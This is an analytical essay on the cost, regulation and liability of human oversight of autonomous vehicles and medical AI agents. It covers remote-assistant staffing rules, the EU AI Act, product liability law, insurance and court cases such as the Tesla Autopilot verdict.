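California sets stricter requirements for remote drivers than for remote assistants. Remote drivers need a state permit, a driving licence held for three years and a nearly clean record, while remote assistants need only a valid licence and training. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these rules from testing to commercial service. A company must also describe how it will limit remote drivers' fatigue. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that only remote drivers of heavy vehicles have a legal limit on their hours.

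One training rule could affect staffing more than the licence does. A company may assign a request only to someone it has trained and certified for that type of request. Take the invented fleet of 3,000 vehicles, whose requests keep 25 people busy on average, and suppose it must answer 99% of them within ten seconds. The Erlang C formula for waiting times gives:

share answered late = P × e^(−(m − a)t/h)

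Here t is the time limit, and the other symbols mean the same as in the earlier staffing calculation. If everyone can handle every request, 33 people are enough. If the requests are split equally among five types and each person is certified for only one, each type needs ten people and the fleet needs 50. Training everyone for all five types would probably cost less than employing 17 more people around the clock.

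Germany's rules give more weight to technical skill. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", who can switch off a vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. The 2022 regulation implementing the law generally required this person to have an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification. If Waymo's remote assistants cost $60 an hour instead of $29, their cost per ride would rise from 85 cents to about $1.76.

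Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't specify a profession, so a hospital could give some reviews to a trained pharmacist at $60 an hour instead of a physician at $120, if national law allows it. This would cut the cost of a 7.5-minute review from $15 to $7.50, but the hospital would have to measure the pharmacist's detection rate separately.

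### How many machines one person may supervise

In guidelines from December 2023, China's transport ministry allowed fully autonomous taxis to operate in approved areas with remote safety staff, provided there was at least one for every three vehicles. An early version of California's Senate Bill 1246, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would also have required one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. A later version, summarised by the California State Assembly, loosened this to one for every five.

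The effect on cost would have been large. At the speed assumed earlier, each Waymo ride takes about 40 minutes of driving, including empty miles. With one person for every three moving vehicles, the company would pay for about 13 minutes of remote work per ride, or $6.44 at $29 an hour. With one person for every five, it would pay $3.87, compared with 85 cents at its February 2026 staffing. Counting parked vehicles too would raise the $6.44 and $3.87 figures.

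Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. Neither the summary of the final bill from Senator Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, nor The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) mentions a ratio.

The state's current regulations don't contain one either. An earlier draft would have made companies assess and report a maximum number of vehicles, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The adopted version requires a company to describe its method for deciding how many assistants must be available at any time. This allows for changes in demand, but describing a method doesn't guarantee that the team will be large enough.

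### How fast they must respond

During the San Francisco blackout, one emergency call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. Afterwards, the time limit for answering became more important than the number of staff. Since 1 July 2026, California has required a dedicated telephone line for emergency services whenever driverless vehicles are on public roads, and someone who understands the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds.

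If such a line received six calls an hour and each took five minutes, one person would answer only 52% of calls within 30 seconds, two would answer 91% and three almost 99%. Keeping three people on duty around the clock at $29 an hour would cost about $14,600 a week. That adds 4 cents a ride for a company with 400,000 rides a week, but $3.65 for one with 4,000. A small company would get fewer calls, but would still need someone on duty at all times. It could reduce the cost by having its remote assistants answer the line, as long as a blackout didn't overwhelm them with both kinds of request.

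San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, urged the state to collect monthly data on how many calls companies answer within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. It complained that neither the proposed rules nor the official reasons for them mentioned such data. Response times on normal calls would also be weak evidence of response times in a crisis. Even if Waymo had answered all 31 of the dispatchers' calls during the blackout on time, its true rate of late answers could still have been as high as about 9%. Regulators could place unannounced test calls instead, including during simulated emergencies. If companies answered 300 in a row on time, the rule of three implies that fewer than 1% would be late under the tested conditions.

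Federal law sets no equivalent limit. Senator Markey's office (2026) noted in a letter to the companies that they face no minimum standard for communication delay. The Legal 500 reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, wrote to developers in July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers. The federal transport department promises new rules on automated driving in its September strategy, but the strategy creates no binding duties.

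### Where they sit

California currently lets companies employ remote staff abroad. The Assembly's overview reports that the DMV accepts foreign driving licences. Senate Bill 1246 will require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold an American licence from 1 July 2028. Early versions of the bill also covered remote assistants and required a California licence.

The difference matters to Waymo because moving its overseas assistants to the United States would raise the earlier cost estimate from 54 to 85 cents per ride. The final law appears to let Waymo keep them overseas because they give advice and do not drive.

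Distance is a better reason to restrict remote driving than remote assistance, since working abroad adds only about a tenth of a second to a message. Markey's other concern, that a hostile group could take over an overseas centre, doesn't depend on delay. A company could partly address that risk by limiting what any remote worker can make a vehicle do.

The new law also requires "local incident technicians" who can go to a vehicle. Keeping one technician on duty around the clock costs about $4,900 a week at $29 an hour. That is 10 cents a ride in a city with 50,000 rides a week, but almost $5 in one with 1,000. The total cost of technicians therefore depends partly on how many cities a company serves, and better software would barely reduce it.

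### What the operator must record

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state dropped disengagement reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. The new reports include "immobilizations", in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely.

Fewer than 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the blackout fit this definition, because the vehicles drove on by themselves after the other stops. The separate reports that the California Public Utilities Commission requires should include those other stops. An evaluator who used only the DMV's figures could conclude that almost nothing had gone wrong.

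Records are also of little use if nobody acts on them. Since January 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty, according to the Assembly's overview. The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now limit the company's fleet size, locations, speed and the weather conditions it operates in, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

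Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Storage is cheap, but six months may be too short to connect a prescription with a harm that appears a year later. The logs also don't show which decisions were correct, so a clinic that does blind second readings of 200 cases a month still has to pay the $6,000 from the earlier budget. The Act doesn't specify how many cases to check this way.

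### Whether mandatory oversight is empty

A rule that requires a physician to approve every renewal doesn't usually state how long the physician must spend on each one. A 7.5-minute check costs $15 and a 30-second glance costs $1. The physician can sign after either, so the clinic has a financial reason to schedule the glance.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 of them and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do well. The human's presence makes a faulty algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt it with less scrutiny and blame the overseer when it fails. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to support any proposed human oversight with evidence. The public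 could review that justification before the agency went ahead.

His policies concern government decisions, but some medical evidence supports the same conclusion. Independent physicians faulted about half of the oversight decisions in the AMIE study. In another trial, planted errors misled physicians who had been trained to use AI. Keeping overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 aims to do, is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself.

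The reply to Green's objection is that regulators can require oversight that works, because its quality can be measured and its cost budgeted. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found more cancers with fewer readings, which is hard to reconcile with the view that human involvement is always a formality. Green's objection is also partly about resources. In Hindi (2025), *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, he observes that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. A regulator could respond by setting a minimum review time or a maximum daily caseload.

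Testing reviewers would cost little compared with the review itself. Suppose a clinic plants 200 errors a year among its 120,000 renewals and reviewers catch 160. The detection rate is 80%, with a lower 95% confidence bound of about 75%. Reviewing the planted errors costs $3,000, or 2.5 cents per renewal, although preparing realistic errors would add to this. A regulator could require a lower bound of at least 70% and publish the results.

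This answers Green's first point better than his second. If a clinic fails the test and keeps using the agent while the clinic "improves training", the physician's signature still gives only the appearance of oversight. The rule needs a consequence for failing, such as suspending the agent or narrowing the list of drugs until reviewers pass. For some tasks, no affordable review may pass, and then Green is right that the regulator should ask whether to allow the agent at all.

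### A fixed ratio or a measured standard

A regulator can set the number of staff or the result they must achieve. Suppose one regulator requires at least one remote assistant for every 50 vehicles, and another requires the company to answer 99% of requests within ten seconds in every hour of service. Under the first rule, the invented fleet of 3,000 vehicles needs 60 assistants. The table compares the two rules for this fleet.

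| Situation | Staff busy on average | Staff required by the ratio | Staff needed to meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 25 | 60 | 33 |
| Better software halves requests | 12.5 | 60 | 19 |
| Power cut triples requests | 75 | 60 | 85 |

At $40 an hour, following the ratio costs 80 cents per vehicle-hour in all three situations. Meeting the standard costs 44 cents in a normal hour and 25 cents after the software improves, so the company saves money by making its vehicles need less help. During the power cut, a company that follows the ratio has too few people even to keep up with requests, and the queue grows until demand falls or vehicles leave the road. Meeting the standard with more staff would cost $1.13 per vehicle-hour. The company could instead keep 33 people and withdraw 2,000 vehicles before the queue forms.

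Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* calls the proposed one-to-three ratio arbitrary and objects that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike. The second objection is strong, since a person who steers one vehicle can't safely steer two others. But the think tank undervalues the practical advantage of a ratio, which an inspector can check by counting people and vehicles. A performance standard depends on data that companies have been reluctant to share, as Senator Markey's office found.

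If the performance standard's 99% requirement applied to a whole year instead of every hour, a fleet with steady demand could answer no requests for 87 hours and still comply. A limit on response time alone would reward quick, careless answers, so the regulator has to count wrong answers as failures too. The regulator would also need a separate limit on harmful events, because a company could meet the time limit by having its vehicles ask for help less often.

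Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from the safety of the whole system. Its safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board will need a licence. In June 2025 the government announced that it would first introduce permits for driverless taxi and bus pilots, in spring 2026, and that it planned the full regulatory system for the second half of 2027. A standard for the whole system lets a company choose between better software and more staff, but severe crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a new fleet meets it.

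A new company could therefore start with a fixed ratio and move to the measured standard once it has the data. In the example, it would employ 60 people until it could show from complete request logs that 33 were enough in normal hours, and from drills that it could add staff or withdraw vehicles in time for a surge. The 27 extra people would cost about $1,080 an hour, or $181,000 a week, so the company would have a strong reason to collect and submit the evidence.

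## How liability and insurance change the cost

Where regulation leaves the amount of review open, an operator's choice depends on how much of the loss from an error it expects to pay. The earlier break-even condition assumed that the operator pays all of it. If whoever decides the amount of review bears only a share s of the loss, review is worthwhile for them when:

p·d·s·L > k_h

In the clinic example, a review costs $15 and prevents an average loss of $140. An operator that bears the whole loss gains $125 per review. One that bears 5% of it would spend $15 to save $7, so it skips the review and leaves patients with the other $133. The operator breaks even when it bears 15/140, or about 11%, of the loss.

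The share s could easily be as low as 5%. It would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, if one in five injured patients made a claim, half of those claims succeeded and the operator paid half of each loss. The real share in medicine may be lower. The Harvard Medical Practice Study estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals in 1984 filed a malpractice claim. At a 2% claim rate, a review would save the operator $2.80 even if every claim succeeded in full.

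A clinician who alone bears the blame has the opposite problem, an incentive to review too many cases. Suppose a $10,000 error would cost the physician who signed off on it $30,000 in legal stress, lost income and career damage, so s is 3. The clinic should skip the routine cases in the earlier example, because a $15 review prevents only $7 of loss. But each of those reviews prevents $21 of loss to the physician, and it costs them nothing if the clinic pays for their time.

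A physician may refuse to use a tool that raises their own liability, even if it saves money overall. If an agent saves the clinic $9 per renewal but adds $1 to the physician's expected liability costs, the clinic and physician together gain $8, but the physician is $1 worse off unless the clinic shares the saving or agrees to cover the claims.

### Who pays when a supervised agent fails

The rules differ between countries, but responsibility usually follows this pattern.

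| Party | When it usually pays | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Their care fell below the professional standard | How carefully they check |
| Hospital or clinic | An employee was negligent, or managers chose or ran the agent carelessly | Review rate, staffing and training |
| Maker | The product was defective | The agent's accuracy and its requests for help |
| Vehicle operator | Its staff or maintenance were negligent, or insurance law makes it pay | Where vehicles run and how many remote staff it employs |
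| Remote assistant | Their own negligence caused the harm, though the employer normally pays | The answer to a single request |

Malpractice law in both the United States and Germany requires a patient to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that American juries choose between experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on experts whom the court appoints. The American standard was traditionally what other physicians customarily do. Some jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would do, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) note in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

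When no employee checks an agent's output, the company that deploys it is the obvious defendant. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay about C$812. Pal and Bhattacharya cite the ruling as evidence that the company is liable, not the software. The sum is too small to justify much oversight. If a human check cost C$5 per conversation, it would pay for itself only if it prevented such an error in more than one in 162 conversations. The errors would have to be even more frequent in practice, because most customers who get a bad answer never sue.

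### Mock juries and radiologists

Real malpractice cases reveal little about how jurors treat clinicians who use AI, because most settle out of court and the rest take years. Researchers have therefore run experiments with invented cases.

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, a missed brain bleed, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The difference between 56% and 50% could be chance. When the AI had missed the bleed and participants were told how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

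These figures could reasonably lead a radiologist to refuse a helpful tool. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 100 bleeds, every patient sues and 56 win. With AI, the radiologist misses only 80, but the AI had flagged all of them, so patients win 75% of their cases. The radiologist then loses 60 lawsuits, four more than without AI, despite missing 20 fewer bleeds.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up study with 282 mock jurors. Each juror considered one of two versions of a case in which a radiologist wrongly overruled an AI that had flagged a bleed. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference is probably between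 11 and 33 percentage points. Radiologists could avoid lawsuits for overruling the AI by ordering further tests whenever it flags something, however doubtful. Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, warns in the same article that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort and everyone pays more for healthcare.

The missed bleed and the brain damage were the same in both versions, so jurors gave credit for a procedure that had not helped the patient. The resulting reduction in liability may also be worth less than the procedure costs. Suppose a radiologist wrongly overrules the AI on one scan in 10,000, one in five of those patients sues, and damages are $1 million. The extra reading then saves $4.40 per scan in expected liability. If a reading costs $10, a hospital should add one only if it also catches more bleeds.

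Tobia and colleagues studied treatment instead of diagnosis. They had about 1,350 American adults judge a physician whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a much higher one, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023–24 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, so a higher score means less risk of liability.

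| Dose the physician gave | AI recommended it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The later paper gives the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

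In 2020, the AI's agreement raised an American physician's score by 1.22 points, whichever dose they gave. Tobia and colleagues predicted that this advantage would grow as medical AI became more common. By 2023 it had shrunk to 0.42 points, although the two samples may differ in other ways. The advantage still matters for oversight because a reviewer who is unsure whether to overrule an agent is legally safer accepting its answer, which adds a financial motive to automation bias.

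### Strict liability for software in the European Union

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly extends this rule to software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a hospital that builds its own prescribing agent could be strictly liable for it.

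Several of the directive's rules make claims about AI easier to prove:

- Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.
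- A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, if it came from a software update under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of a necessary safety update.

Defendants can rebut the presumptions. They can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may become common in cases involving language models whose behaviour surprises their developers.

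The most important rule for human oversight is in Article 13. If a defective agent orders the wrong dose and a physician negligently approves it, the physician's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. The maker therefore can't use human approval as a defense against the patient's claim, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards.

This gives makers a stronger reason to improve their agents, but it can weaken the hospital's reason to check them. If patients sue only the maker, and the maker recovers nothing from the hospital, the hospital's s is zero. The maker can correct this in the sales contract by requiring a minimum detection rate or making the hospital pay for errors its reviewers should have caught. The directive forbids contracts that limit the injured person's rights, but the maker and the hospital can still agree on how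 to split the compensation.

A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft.

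National rules will also differ. Finland, for example, will not allow the defence that the defect was undiscoverable. The old rules will still cover products already on the market, so the two systems will run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The new rules cover death, injury, and damage to private property and data. They don't cover purely financial losses (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026), so they wouldn't have helped Air Canada's customer.

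### Britain's authorised companies

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every self-driving vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system is on. They don't have to watch the road and are immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, but they must stay awake, be fit to drive and take over when the vehicle prompts them. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seatbelts. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, its licensed operator handles maintenance, insurance and breakdowns. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to hide or misrepresent safety information.

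Compensation comes through a 2018 law. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) explains that the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the sensor supplier, the software developer or the fleet operator made the mistake.

Human supervision could make it harder for a pedestrian hit by one of London's first robotaxis to get compensation. Uber and the British company Wayve launched the service in September 2026 with a safety driver in each car. Permits for driverless passenger services had been available since May, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the companies used ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver. Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force, and the 2018 law applies only when nobody has to control or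 monitor the vehicle. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the solicitors' firm Anthony Gold, argues that the safety driver's presence therefore appears to rule out automatic payment by the insurer. The pedestrian might then have to prove that someone was negligent.

Britain may also follow the EU on software. In October 2026, the Law Commission proposed in its *Product liability* project to bring software and AI under strict liability, with a presumption of defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. Its final report is due in late 2027.

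### The Autopilot verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot assists with steering and speed but requires the driver to supervise it constantly. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

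In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make the driver, McGee, inattentive. Tesla had to pay $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. It had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. McGee had settled separately.

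Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, which is 33% of the total loss of about $129 million, so without punitive damages its share of the loss, s, would be 0.33. With them, Tesla owes about 1.9 times the loss. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The cap would reduce what Tesla owes to about 1.3 times the loss.

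The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagrees, saying such damages encourage companies to build safer products. Which side is right depends on how often comparable crashes lead to a verdict like the $243M one. If about 53% of them did and Tesla paid nothing for the rest, it would bear the full loss on average. At a lower rate, it would bear less than the full loss, even with the punitive damages.

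A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but on 9 November Tesla again urged the appeal court to throw it out, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Blaming this person protects the system and the company behind it.

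The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description best. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, despite the company's design and supervision failures. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The fit is imperfect because an attentive driver could have stopped the car, although the job made it hard to stay attentive.

The Tesla verdict fits only partly. The jury put most of the fault on McGee, who had real control and was pressing the accelerator at the time, but it also held the company responsible for encouraging his inattention. The plaintiffs argue that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). From January 2027, Britain will forbid companies to market a car as "self-driving" without official approval (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates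 to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). This should make such misunderstandings less likely.

The radiologists in the mock trials differ from the people Elish describes. Jurors judged them more harshly when they overruled an AI that was right, a decision they fully controlled, but not when the AI failed too. A physician who has 30 seconds to approve each renewal would be closer to Elish's description, but these experiments did not test that situation. Air Canada had no employee in the conversation to blame, so it tried, unsuccessfully, to blame the chatbot. A company may therefore find a human reviewer legally useful even if the reviewer catches nothing, which is another reason to measure how often reviewers catch errors.

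### What insurance does to the liability share

Insurance can undo the incentive that liability creates. If the insurer pays every claim for a fixed premium, errors cost the clinic nothing extra and s is close to zero. An excess, the part of each claim the clinic pays, restores some of the incentive. With an excess of $1,000 on a $10,000 loss, s is 10% and a $15 review saves the clinic only $14. An excess of $2,000 raises the saving to $28, so the clinic reviews. The insurer could instead require a minimum review rate or detection rate as a condition of cover.

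Some makers take on the liability. The maker of the autonomous eye test IDx-DR has said it accepts liability for the test's results and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has called for this since 2019, arguing that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage the risk. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its prescribing AI. In both cases a clinician can use the system without taking the blame for its mistakes, and the company pays for weaknesses that only it can fix.

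Other insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A clinic with such an exclusion must pay for its own losses from generative AI, which gives it a stronger reason to review the AI's work, but it may be unable to pay for a serious injury.

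Insurers could eventually use claims records to price an agent's reliability. Suppose they see 10 claims averaging $200,000 in a million renewals by one agent. The expected cost is $2 per renewal, though with only 10 claims the true figure could plausibly be from about $1 to $3.70. By the rule of three, a new agent with no claims in 100,000 renewals could still have a rate as high as 30 claims per million, or $6 per renewal at the same average claim. A cautious insurer would charge the new agent more until it had a longer record, and a buyer could see from the difference in premium how much that uncertainty costs.

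The number of claims can understate the number of errors. If only 2% of injured patients claim, 10 claims represent 500 injuries. In transport, insurers must also establish whether the software or a person was driving. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to the vehicle data needed for this as one of the most significant unresolved issues for British motor insurers.

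### Whether liability leads to the right amount of review

In theory, an operator that pays for all the harm it causes will choose the right amount of review without a regulator's help. It knows its own costs and error rates better than a regulator does, and can adjust its reviews as the agent improves. This works best for a company such as Waymo, which both develops the software and runs the fleet, so it can shift little of the blame to others. Crash victims also usually know at once that a vehicle hit them. Operators can also lose far more than a court would award. Cruise lost its California permits after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors ended the robotaxi programme the following year.

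Long lawsuits weaken the incentive that liability creates. The Benavides case has lasted more than seven years, and a company that discounts future costs by 8% a year would value a payment due in seven years at 58% of its face value. By then the company has replaced the software and perhaps the managers who set the review rate, so a verdict can influence later designs but comes too late to correct the policy that caused the crash.

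Proof is also difficult and expensive. According to Hoodline (2026), the Benavides plaintiffs relied on crash data they recovered through a technical extraction, which Tesla's lawyers challenged. The effort made sense because the case was worth tens of millions of dollars. A patient who has a week of side effects from an unsuitable prescription renewal has no comparable reason to hire an expert, so an operator can ignore many small harms even if their total is large.

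Companies also keep much of the relevant evidence secret. The driverless vehicle companies that refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff intervene might have to tell a court, but only after someone is hurt and sues. Settlements often keep the answers private, so other operators and insurers can't learn from them. The EU's disclosure rules help individual claimants but don't require anyone to publish intervention rates.

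An operator can't pay more than it has. If a start-up with $1 million in assets and insurance causes a $20 million injury, it pays at most 5% of the harm (s = 5%), even if a lawsuit is certain. Liability is therefore weakest for rare catastrophes, which are also the hardest to measure in advance. The EU directive lets countries compensate victims of insolvent companies from special funds, preferably without public money. The German parliament has asked its government to consider both such a fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. A fund would compensate the victim but give the start-up no reason to review more. Compulsory insurance could do both if the insurer checks how well the reviewers detect errors and sets the premium accordingly.
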